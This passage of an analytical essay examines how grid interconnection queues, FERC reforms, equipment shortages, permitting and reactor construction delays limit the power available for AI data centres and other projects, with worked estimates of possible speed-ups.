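PJM's three impact studies together took an average of 455 days, or about 15 months. The last developers in the batch applied in October 2020 and waited about 40 months for the first study to begin in January 2024. The earliest waited almost 70 months. The whole process, from request to agreement, therefore took between five and nearly eight years, and the studies accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of that time. The waiting probably includes some earlier studies under PJM's old rules, so all study work would account for a somewhat larger share.

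Much of this wait came from the backlog. PJM effectively closed its queue to new projects in 2022 to deal with the old ones, as Utility Dive reported, and did not take new applications again until 2026. During those years, a developer with a good site and a ready buyer could do nothing to speed up a request.

Smaller plants get connection agreements sooner. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from request to agreement was 12 months for plants under 5 megawatts and about 30 months for plants of 20 megawatts or more. The wait jumps at 20 megawatts, where a different federal procedure begins, and plants well above that size wait no longer than plants just over it. This suggests that the procedure affects the wait more than the difficulty of the engineering does.

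Texas also suggests that connection times depend heavily on the rules. Most grid operators require upgrades to the wider network where a new plant would overload it. The Texas operator, ERCOT, connects the plant without them and orders it to produce less when the lines are full. Since 2010, requests there have taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months elsewhere for a similar type of connection. The drawback is that a Texan plant may not be able to sell all its power. Developers seem to accept this, since Texas also has the highest completion rate of any region, at 22% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019.

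PJM says its own queue is no longer the obstacle. Its planning chief, Jason Connell, wrote that the process "is not standing in the way of generation development", according to Power Magazine. He said PJM had cleared 103 GW of projects, of which 23 GW had gone into service. Another 54 GW needed nothing more from PJM but remained unbuilt, and developers blamed permits most often. The remaining 26 GW withdrew after signing.

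PJM has an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures do show that approval often isn't enough. The wait for approval could still be why some of these projects haven't been built, because a developer who waits five years for an agreement may find that the buyer has gone elsewhere or the equipment costs twice as much.

### The 2023 reform and the fast tracks

Until recently, most grid operators took requests in the order they arrived and often studied them one at a time. A place in line was cheap, so developers had reason to claim one before they knew whether they would build. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, issued Order 2023 to end this. Grid operators must now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready. Developers must pay higher deposits, control 90% of their site when they apply and all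 of it by the facilities study, and pay penalties if they withdraw. Grid operators also face penalties when they miss deadlines.

Group studies help because engineers can run the model once for hundreds of plants, and the plants split the cost of shared upgrades. Withdrawals still lead to restudies, however, because each one shifts costs to the rest of the group. In PJM's first batch under its new rules, which it adopted shortly before the federal order, 306 projects entered the first study, 216 the second and 130 the third. The projects that left had spent an average of 536 days in the process. The average for the second batch is 440 days so far, but that batch has one phase left and later departures will raise the figure.

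Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed projects nationally in 2025, partly because of the reforms. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* also cites that year's changes in federal tax law, and very large groups of projects reaching the stage where developers must decide whether to proceed. Those groups were at MISO and at SPP, the operator for the central plains. The effect differs greatly by region. California's queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), while the queues in Texas and the central plains grew.

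In the first half of 2026, the median project that withdrew had spent 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Interconnection.fyi reads this as evidence that the reform is working, because developers now learn sooner from studies that a project won't be profitable. That is plausible, and it would mean fewer late restudies. But part of the fall may have happened because the oldest projects had already left, so those that withdrew later were younger on average.

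Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years after applying to connect, compared with 5.5 years for 2025. The reform explains little of this improvement, because a typical plant in that group applied in about 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reported in June that an evaluation for Advanced Energy United had found no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests faster. Plants that applied under the new rules in 2025 or 2026 will not appear in the figures for finished plants for several more years.

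Several operators have opened fast tracks for plants they want urgently. PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, each for a project of at least 250 megawatts that can come online within three years, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. MISO proposed a similar three-year limit for its scheme and a cap of 68 projects. FERC accepted the scheme in July 2025 and let MISO study more requests under it that November, according to Troutman Energy Report's *MISO to Expand Number of Interconnection Requests It Can Study* (2025).

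If fast-tracked plants do start within three years, at least some projects can avoid two or more of the usual five years. But the operators pick projects that already have land, equipment and money, and the fast track is quick partly because few plants may use it. Advanced Energy United complains that the schemes have mainly helped expensive plants that burn fuel. The schemes shorten the wait for a few dozen projects but don't raise the number of studies that engineers can finish in a year. Software could do more to raise that number.

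### Studies that take days

MISO has gone furthest with automation. It uses SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies, for the first of its three study phases. The program builds the grid model from the application data, finds the overloads, selects upgrades by written rules and estimates what each plant would owe. It then adds the upgrades to the model and checks that they fix the overloads. Westphal reported that SUGAR cut the work from months to days and found more than 99% of the grid problems that MISO's existing software had found.

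In March 2025, FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to grid operators that the program had taken 10 days to repeat a manual study that had taken nearly two years, with largely similar results (*Commissioner Rosner’s Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*). Taken literally, that is a speed-up of about 70 times. However, the two years must include a good deal of waiting for data, reviews and corrections, and the 10-day run had the advantage of inputs that people had already sorted out. The comparison is a fair measure of how fast the calculations can be done, but a poor guide to how soon a developer will get an answer.

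MISO's next group, from 2022, began its first phase in March 2023, according to a MISO study report. The rules allow about 100 days for that phase, but it took about 28 months. Westphal credits the Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR) with its completion in July 2025. RTO Insider's page on SUGAR later reported that the 2022 and 2023 groups had fallen behind schedule again while MISO worked to produce results with the new process.

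MISO's *Definitive Planning Phase Schedule* lists the reasons for such delays, including late work by the companies that own the lines, restudies, studies by neighbouring grids, pending FERC rulings and results that MISO still needs from earlier groups. One entry cites the difficulty of modelling so many plants at once. Better software could help with several of these, since utilities could automate their studies too. But every organisation in the chain would have to use it, because MISO could finish a calculation in ten days and still have to wait for a utility that takes six months over its part.

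PJM uses AI at an earlier stage. Tapestry, a Google project for electricity grids, developed a tool called HyperQ that helps PJM's staff review the large volumes of data in applications. PJM has published no before-and-after times and says it will evaluate the tool during its current round of 715 projects. Without any such tool in the impact studies, the first phase took 120 days for the first batch of 306 projects and 117 days for the second batch of 450. Studying projects in groups had apparently already reduced the effect of their number on study time.

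On November 20, 2026, FERC approved rule changes that MISO had proposed to clear the older groups in its queue, which contain about 125 GW. MISO said those groups would have faced further delay without the changes (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). State regulators had supported the plan, saying it could "materially accelerate" the work while leaving MISO responsible for reliability (Howland, 2026, *States, renewable developers back MISO’s accelerated interconnection queue plan*). More than a year after the 10-day demonstration, MISO still needed FERC's permission to change its procedure before it could expect to reduce the backlog.

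### How much faster studies would help

Amdahl's law can be applied using the times from the PJM batch. A developer who applied in October 2020 waited about 40 months for the studies to begin. The studies took 15 months, and decisions and the agreement took another seven. If construction then takes the median 35 months, the plant starts about 97 months after the request. This is only a rough guide because it combines one region's queue with a national median.

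| What AI changes | Months from request to operation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 1 |
| Impact studies take no time | 82 | 1.2 |
| Impact studies take no time and the backlog disappears | 42 | 2.3 |
| Everything up to the agreement takes no time | 35 | 2.8 |

The second row applies Amdahl's law with p as only the time that engineers spend on the studies, about 15% of the total. This understates what AI could do, because the 40-month wait was largely a queue for the same engineers' attention. If a study takes days, an operator can repeat it after each withdrawal, and later groups don't have to wait for earlier ones. This is why the third row is so much better than the second. To achieve the third row, utilities would have to automate their share of the work, and regulators would have to accept the results and allow operators to drop steps that made sense only when studies were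 slow.

PJM says it has cleared the backlog from its old queues and expects to process each new project in one to two years. For a plant that applies now, the 97 months might therefore be closer to 57, mostly because of new rules and a four-year pause in applications. If impact studies were instant, the 57 months would fall to 42, making the process 1.4 times as fast. If operators keep their queues short, most of the remaining time will come after the agreement.

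If AI makes applications cheaper to prepare, developers could refill the queue. The deposits and land requirement in Order 2023 guard against this, because developers with better software must still raise the money and reach an agreement with a landowner.

In 2025 PJM connected only about 2.1 GW of new generation, nearly all of it solar, according to Energy-Storage.news. By August 2026, projects totalling 51 GW had signed agreements but had not yet come online. State permits and equipment shortages had stalled or slowed many of them. At the 2025 pace, connecting those projects alone would take about 24 years. PJM expects demand to rise by up to 70 GW by 2038, mainly because of data centres and other large customers. Faster studies would let PJM approve more projects, but developers would still need transformers, turbines and permits to build them.

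## Powering a gigawatt AI data centre

Data centres queue for grid connections, as power plants do. A large load is a single customer, such as a data centre, that draws as much power as a town or city. Companies are now building AI data centres that will draw a gigawatt or more, so a power shortage could slow AI itself as well as its effects on the rest of the economy.

### Memphis and Abilene

Two of the best-known sites got their power in different ways. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its Colossus data centre in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the first site of Stargate, a data centre programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank. The dates below come from announcements by the companies and local officials.

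| Step | Memphis | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land | xAI's plans became public in June 2024 | The energy company Lancium announced a campus there in 2021 |
| Shell | The factory was already standing | Crusoe began two buildings in June 2024 and six more in March 2025 |
| Power source | Gas turbines on site, then the grid | The grid, plus a gas plant on site |
| Chips | 100,000 by early September 2024 | First racks in June 2025 |
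| First operation | July 2024 | By September 2025 |
| Expansion | 200,000 chips by early 2025 | Crusoe aimed for 1.2 GW by mid-2026 |

Musk said the first 100,000 chips took 122 days from start to finish. The full 150-megawatt grid connection came only in May 2025, about ten months after the first chips started running. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the operator of a Tennessee site that is evidently this one first installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines to bridge the gap, then cut back once the grid connection and 150 megawatts of backup batteries were running. No larger data centre has yet used on-site generation as its main source of power.

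Both projects also had a head start. xAI didn't have to put up a building, and Crusoe built on land that Lancium had spent years preparing for a large electricity customer. Crusoe took about 15 months from breaking ground to first operation, and a developer starting today with undeveloped land and no secured grid connection would need longer.

### Building is faster than connecting

The IEA says companies typically deliver a data centre in one to two years. The things it depends on often take longer.

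| What the project needs | Typical time | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 2 years | Construction |
| Large transformers | 2 to 3 years | Queueing time at the factory |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Queueing time at the factory |
| A grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places | Queueing time, studies and new lines |

A developer can pursue all of these at once. If the building takes two years and the connection takes five, finishing the building in one year would not open the data centre any sooner, because it would then stand empty for four years instead of three.

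Before connecting a large load, a grid operator must check that existing lines can carry the extra power, much as it does for a new power plant. Requests to connect large loads are growing even faster than requests from generators. In Texas, they totalled 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres made up about three quarters of the 2024 total. Texas's record demand is 85 GW, so most of these projects can't be built soon, and many developers have probably applied in several places for a single data centre. But the operator doesn't know in advance which requests are serious.

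Developers don't seem to go far to find spare grid capacity. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) shows that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Sites near cities are close to builders and technicians, but also to many of the residents who object. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition and other local concerns blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

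### What the IEA expects by 2030

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The IEA's central projection for all data centres in 2030 is 950 TWh, or about 3% of world electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects about 1,000 TWh for the same year (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

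The IEA has barely changed these projections since April 2025, although the largest data centre companies planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. This is because it expects shortages to prevent companies from turning all of that money into operating data centres before 2030. It now considers its high-growth scenario less likely in the next few years, but sees more room for growth after 2030, when new factories and power lines should have eased the shortages.

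The agency names four main bottlenecks: the grid connections and power equipment in the table, and chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging, the last stage of making a chip, encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. There was too little packaging capacity in 2025. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy, then became scarce too. A leading AI system held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will hold more than 1,000 in 2027, and each gigabyte takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. New memory factories take about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

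Analysts estimate that the memory available through 2027 can supply at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year. In the IEA's central projection, companies add about 20 GW a year by 2030. If every data centre got a grid connection tomorrow, memory would therefore soon become the limit, which is a small-scale example of the weak-link argument.

The limits on chips also make the IEA's projection hard to interpret. Its model calculates electricity use from the number of servers that the computer industry expects to ship. The result therefore doesn't show how many data centres companies would build if power were plentiful, or which of the four bottlenecks matters most. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, argues that the main bottleneck is the grid rather than chips, and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. That may be right for particular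 sites, but the memory figures suggest that chips are nearly as scarce as grid capacity.

### Why turbine makers are slow to expand

In a gas turbine, burning gas spins blades that drive a generator. Buyers placed more orders for gas turbines in 2025 than in any of the previous 25 years. US customers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the world total, which puts world orders at roughly 130 GW. The leading makers can together produce 50 to 60 GW a year. At that rate, a buyer facing a five-year wait has 250 to 300 GW of orders ahead of it.

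AI is only partly responsible for the long wait for turbines. The IEA could trace about 10% of US turbine orders to plants that will supply data centres directly. Another 24 GW of orders were in states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing quickly, but utilities there also need turbines for new factories and electric heating. Outside the US, data centres played little part except in a few countries such as Ireland and Malaysia. Some buyers are also ordering early because of the wait, which makes it longer.

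The makers plan to expand, but carefully:

| Maker | Plan |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova (US) | 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028, in existing factories |
| Siemens Energy (Germany) | From 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030, without larger premises |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | 30% more capacity, mostly through short-term improvements |

Turbine makers are cautious about expanding because orders stayed weak for years after the last boom, and a new factory pays for itself only if customers keep buying long after the current rush. If some of today's orders are duplicates, or investors lose patience with AI, a maker that doubled its capacity could be left with an idle factory. A maker with a full order book can also raise its prices without building anything. Smaller turbine makers, which have less existing capacity to protect, are bolder. Caterpillar plans to raise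 turbine production by 250% by 2030, and the aircraft company Boom Supersonic plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

Better engineering could help somewhat, for example by getting more turbines out of an existing factory, but it would not remove the risk that demand collapses. Customers could take on that risk by paying large deposits or guaranteeing orders for ten years, and AI companies are rich enough to do so. Even then, manufacturers would have to build new factories and train workers for them.

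Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel along power lines and then be used in buildings. The IEA reports shortages of the special steel used in their cores and of skilled workers to make them. AI could do some of the design work, but it can't yet replace the people who wind the coils.

### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can build their own power plant. Gas is the usual choice, especially in the US, where it is cheap. xAI did this quickly in Memphis with portable turbines, many of them rented, but there aren't enough turbines to rent for dozens of data centres to do the same.

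A plant that serves a single customer needs a lot of spare capacity. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because it breaks down and needs maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW data centre relies on turbines of 100 megawatts each, every one of which is available 95% of the time, and that they fail independently:

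| Turbines | Total capacity | Time per year with less than 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | About 5 months |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | About a week |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | About 4 hours |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | About 3 minutes |

To reach its target, the data centre would need 16 turbines to supply the output of ten. The IEA estimates that data centres need 30% to 70% extra capacity, depending on the size and reliability of the turbines. Smaller turbines need less reserve capacity because each failure removes less power, though they cost more per kilowatt. But turbines don't always fail independently. If they share one pipeline, a leak can stop them all, so some sites also need tanks of liquid fuel or diesel generators.

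The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers on the grid in Texas or Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs about three times as much, on-site power would cost $190 to $300.

Even so, on-site power can be worth the extra cost. A 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity uses about 6.1 TWh a year, so on-site power would add roughly $0.7 to $1 billion to its annual bill. Building and equipping the data centre costs $40 to $50 billion. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, a year of standing idle wastes at least $8 billion. This figure overstates the loss from a delay, because a company that expects one can buy its chips later or install them elsewhere. But if on-site power saves even a few months of idle time, it is still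 well worth the extra cost.

The IEA warns that on-site generation may be no faster than waiting for the grid. A developer who orders new turbines today faces the five-year wait, and may also need a pipeline and an air-pollution permit. The agency used satellite images to track 63 planned plants with a total capacity of 50 GW. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share on which construction had not begun fell from nearly 90% to 75%, but the completed share stayed at about 5%. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough to meet 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare capacity. In the US, that would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

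### Batteries, flexible connections and spare power

An AI data centre is hard to run without batteries, though they can't replace a power plant because they only store electricity. Thousands of chips working on the same training run start and stop together, so power demand can change very quickly. In one documented case, demand from part of a data centre rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical quick-start gas turbine can change its output by about half its capacity in a minute, or less than 1% in a second. Batteries supply the difference and protect the grid from these swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of longer-lasting batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

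With batteries, a data centre can also agree to draw less power from the grid when demand is highest. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. In a region that can supply 10 GW, for example, demand might exceed 9 GW for only 50 hours a year. A new 1 GW data centre that needed grid power at all times would have to wait for new lines and plants. One that agreed to stop drawing grid power during those hours could connect now. It would lose less than 0.6% of its running time, or none if its batteries and generators could take over.

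This could help on a large scale. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as large loads. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. That upper limit depends on regulators changing their rules. Flexible connections also become less useful as more data centres sign up. If ten of them share the spare capacity in the example, the busy period lasts much longer than 50 hours, and a battery that lasts a few hours can't supply a data centre through a week of cold weather.

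A data centre can instead move next to a power plant that already has a grid connection. In 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon avoids most of the wait, but other customers have to replace the electricity they used to get from the plant unless someone builds new plants. Microsoft's deal to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island adds 835 megawatts of supply, but there are few closed reactors to restart.

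These options mostly suit the first developers to use them. A few dozen companies can rent turbines, promise to use less power when the grid is strained, or buy a nuclear plant's output, but supplying hundreds of companies requires a larger grid.

### New rules for connecting large loads

The US has long had standard federal rules for connecting power plants to the grid, but not for connecting large electricity users. States regulate sales to customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. A gigawatt data centre falls under both, because it is a customer that can affect the transmission network across several states.

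On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up connections for large loads, as Bracewell (2026), a law firm, recounts. FERC proposed standard procedures and received more than 3,500 pages of comments. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover five subjects:

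- faster applications and studies, including alternatives to new lines
- who pays for upgrades
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for loads that can cut their demand
- studying power plants together with the large loads they will serve

Each operator also had 30 days to explain how it would make sure there was enough generation for existing and new large loads.

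Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders didn't change any rules themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reports that this approach protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority. But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

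PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large loads that had not arranged for matching new generation. This would let data centres connect before there were enough power plants, without putting other customers at risk of blackouts. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. The commission found that it intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

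On November 16, the major grid operators filed proposals with FERC to change how large loads connect to the grid. PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and cost transparency.

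A joint study can reduce construction as well as paperwork. Suppose a 1 GW data centre and a 1 GW gas plant want to connect at the same substation. If engineers study them separately, they may find that the lines need strengthening to bring in 1 GW for the data centre, and again to carry out 1 GW from the plant. With a joint study, they can account for the plant's output nearly cancelling out the data centre's demand while both are running. The lines still need enough capacity for times when only one is running, but a data centre that can cut its demand when needed could reduce that requirement.

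If FERC approves the proposal and PJM keeps to the schedule, the study would take no longer than putting up the building, but the developer would still have to wait for transformers and any new lines. Almost 13 months passed between Wright's letter and the November filings, which are still proposals. The IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. At that pace, it would more than double in 13 months. AI could have read the comments and drafted the proposals in days, but it could not have settled whether Washington or the states should decide.

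### Has scarce power slowed AI?

Without these shortages, companies would probably have more computing power today. Whether AI would also be much more capable depends on how easily other kinds of progress can make up for less electricity. Economists would call this the elasticity of substitution between power and ideas.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. If researchers find a training method that needs half as many calculations, the same data centre can do twice as much useful work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A 2024 estimate cited by the IEA is that the required computing halves every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

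These gains are much larger than those from additional power. The IEA expects electricity use at AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or to grow about 1.25-fold a year. Leading AI chips also do 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year. Multiplying the three gives a rough yearly gain in effective computing:

| | With the sixfold estimate | With the 2.8-fold estimate |
|---|---|---|
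| Power grows as the IEA expects | 10 times | 4.7 times |
| Power stops growing | 8 times | 3.8 times |

Better algorithms and chips would make up for the missing tripling of power in about six months on the sixfold estimate, or about ten months on the lower one. A halt in power growth until 2030 would therefore set AI back by less than a year, provided algorithms and chips kept improving at the same speed.

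That condition may well fail, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Without more computing power, researchers might soon run out of improvements they could test. They would also need new chips to benefit from better hardware, and those chips depend on memory and packaging.

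Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A gigawatt could power and cool roughly 670,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that xAI first installed in Memphis. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Companies need a gigawatt for years because they also run experiments, train larger models and serve their customers.

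Customers would probably be the first to feel a shortage of power. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, but people are giving AI much bigger tasks. A simple text answer takes a fraction of a watt-hour. The IEA estimates that an agent, which is an AI system that works in several steps, can use about 50 watt-hours on one moderately complex job. The 465 TWh it expects AI data centres to use in 2030 would be enough for about nine trillion such jobs, or three a day for every person on Earth. This ignores training and cooling, which would lower the figure, and further gains in efficiency, which would raise it. Replacing most mental work could take far more than three jobs a day per person, so whether power runs short depends heavily on whether efficiency keeps improving faster than use grows.

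AI companies can also outbid most other buyers for turbines, transformers and existing power plants, because power equipment is a small share of the cost of a data centre. Enough gas turbines to reliably power a 1 GW data centre cost about $2 to $4 billion, compared with $40 to $50 billion for the data centre itself. If turbine prices doubled, the whole project would become at most about 10% more expensive, whereas a utility or a steelworks might cancel its plans. AI could therefore keep growing through a shortage, but factories, electric heating and other parts of the physical economy would have to wait longer for power.

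## Permits for power lines and reactors

AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines, but money does much less to speed up permits. Long power lines are the hardest to permit because the developer needs consent from almost everyone along the route.

SunZia is a wind farm in central New Mexico with a 550-mile line that carries its power to Arizona. Planning began in 2006, and the project was complete in June 2026. Parent, Symank and Bond (2025), engineers whose firms designed SunZia, report that building the line in the field took only two years.

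### Twenty years for one power line

Heatmap's *The Long, Strange Success Story of America’s Biggest Clean Energy Project* gives the most complete history of the project up to 2024. The dates of the second federal review come from the Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023).

| Period | What happened | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to June 2008 | Utilities and developers agree that the region needs a line, and the developer applies to cross federal land | 2 years | Desk work |
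| June 2008 to June 2013 | The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, studies routes and their effects | 5 years | Desk work, surveys and consultation |
| June 2013 to January 2015 | The Pentagon objects, and the developer agrees to bury part of the line | 1.5 years | Bargaining |
| January 2015 to March 2020 | New Mexico refuses a permit, and a new partner looks for a better route | 5 years | Bargaining and desk work |
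| March 2020 to May 2023 | The Bureau reviews the new route | 3 years | Desk work and consultation |
| 2023 to June 2026 | Crews build and test the project | 3 years | Construction |

Time spent bargaining counts as legal time because the law requires the other side's consent. But no rule sets how long people may take to agree, so it isn't a legal minimum.

The developer, SouthWestern Power Group, had hoped to open the line in 2013. That summer, just after the Bureau finished its study, the Pentagon objected that the route ran too close to a missile range. Martin Heinrich, a senator from New Mexico, asked a laboratory at MIT to check. The laboratory found that the line would interfere with the range but that the developer could limit the harm, and the Pentagon and the developer settled on burying five miles of cable.

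Federal approval in 2015 covered only federal land. In 2018 New Mexico's utility commission rejected the plan for crossing the Rio Grande and asked for more information. Birdwatchers feared that sandhill cranes, which winter there in large flocks, would fly into the wires. Pattern Energy, which joined the project that year, hired researchers to track the cranes and proposed following an existing power line through a wildlife refuge. The new route suited both the birdwatchers and the Pentagon without any of the line having to be buried, but it needed a new federal review.

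Some of that second review was probably avoidable. In 2013 the Bureau ruled out the refuge because of limits on commercial use, without considering whether SunZia could share the corridors of existing lines there. Another part of the new route follows a line that did not exist in 2013, so the Bureau could not have identified the whole route then.

The formal periods for public involvement took up 150 days of the second review, or 13% of the time from application to decision. People had 30 days to suggest issues, 90 to comment on the draft and 30 to protest against the final version.

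Lawsuits did little to delay this line. Two tribes and two conservation groups sued in January 2024 over the line's route through the San Pedro Valley in Arizona, arguing that the government had not studied the valley's cultural importance as a whole. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, holding that the groups had sued in time (Bloomberg Law, *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal*, 2025). By then crews had already finished the line through the valley, according to the Copper Courier (2025).

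Other long American power lines have had similar trouble. In *How Grid Projects Get Stuck*, Ansolabehere, Bergquist and colleagues (2024) examined three and estimated that each took roughly 15 years to reach construction. The dates they give for one, a line through Maine, suggest a shorter time, since Massachusetts asked for bids only in 2017. That line had all its main state and federal permits by 2021, when Maine's voters chose by 60% to 40% to stop it. The state's highest court overturned the vote a year later, and work resumed in 2023.

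In January 2016, China's state-owned grid company began building a line about 3,300 km long from Changji, in the far west, to Guquan, in the east. The line opened in 2019 and is nearly four times as long as SunZia's. Both countries can evidently build a very long line within a few years, so the minimum time needed for construction explains little of SunZia's two decades.

### Vogtle, where the building ran late

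Nuclear reactors can take much longer to build than to license. In March 2008 the utility Southern Company applied for a licence to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, granted it in February 2012. Crews poured the first concrete for the first reactor, Vogtle 3, in March 2013. They expected to take about four years to build it but took ten. The cost of the pair rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion.

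*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains what went wrong. The AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse, is assembled from hundreds of large prefabricated modules. Cranes lower them through the open top of the building in a strict order, so one late or faulty module can delay all later work. Several were late or faulty because the United States had not built a reactor from scratch for decades and had lost many of the factories and workers it needed. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the pandemic then made labour even scarcer.

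The most expensive mistake was starting construction with an unfinished design. The NRC had licensed Vogtle as if the design were complete, so the owners needed its approval for many of the changes they made while building, and they ended up with more than 180 licence amendments. The engineering firm Bechtel found that "the issued design is often not constructible" at a sister project in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned after spending over $9 billion.

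Much of Vogtle's construction delay came from design work, which is done at a desk, that engineers had not done or had done badly before construction began. AI might have helped more by finding design errors, such as a pipe that ran through a wall, than by speeding up the licence application, but it could not have made up for the shortage of welders.

### The same reactor in China

China has built the AP1000 first as an imported design and then in its own version, the CAP1000. The construction times below run from first concrete to commercial operation.

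| Reactor | First concrete | In operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.3 |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 |
| Sanmen 1, China | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 |
| Haiyang 2, China | June 2010 | January 2019 | 8.6 |
| Haiyang 3, China (CAP1000) | July 2022 | Due 2027 | About 5 |

Haiyang 3 seems to be keeping to its schedule. It completed its hot tests in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026). These tests run the reactor's systems at working temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel. Its owner aimed to connect it to the grid by the end of the year.

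China's first AP1000s took almost as long to build as Vogtle, despite having a different regulator and opponents with far less power to stop a project. American law is therefore unlikely to explain most of Vogtle's delay. China is building its later reactors in a little over half the time, with much the same design and at some of the same sites. If they finish on time, inexperience, design changes and unreliable suppliers must have accounted for at least four of the nine years the first reactors took.

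The shortest physically possible construction time for a reactor is at most five years. A 2006 plan allowed 42 months from first concrete to operation, but no AP1000 has been built that fast. A Chinese-designed reactor at Changjiang took about five and a half years, from March 2021 to September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). Larger crews, more shifts or better modules might bring the time well below five years, but nobody has shown how far.

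Vogtle 3 took about 184 months from licence application to operation, including 13 months between receiving the licence and pouring the first concrete. Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much each kind of improvement would have shortened that time.

| What changes | Months from application to operation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1 |
| The NRC decides in 18 months instead of 47 | 155 | 1.2 |
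| Construction takes 56 months, China's current target | 116 | 1.6 |
| Both | 87 | 2.1 |

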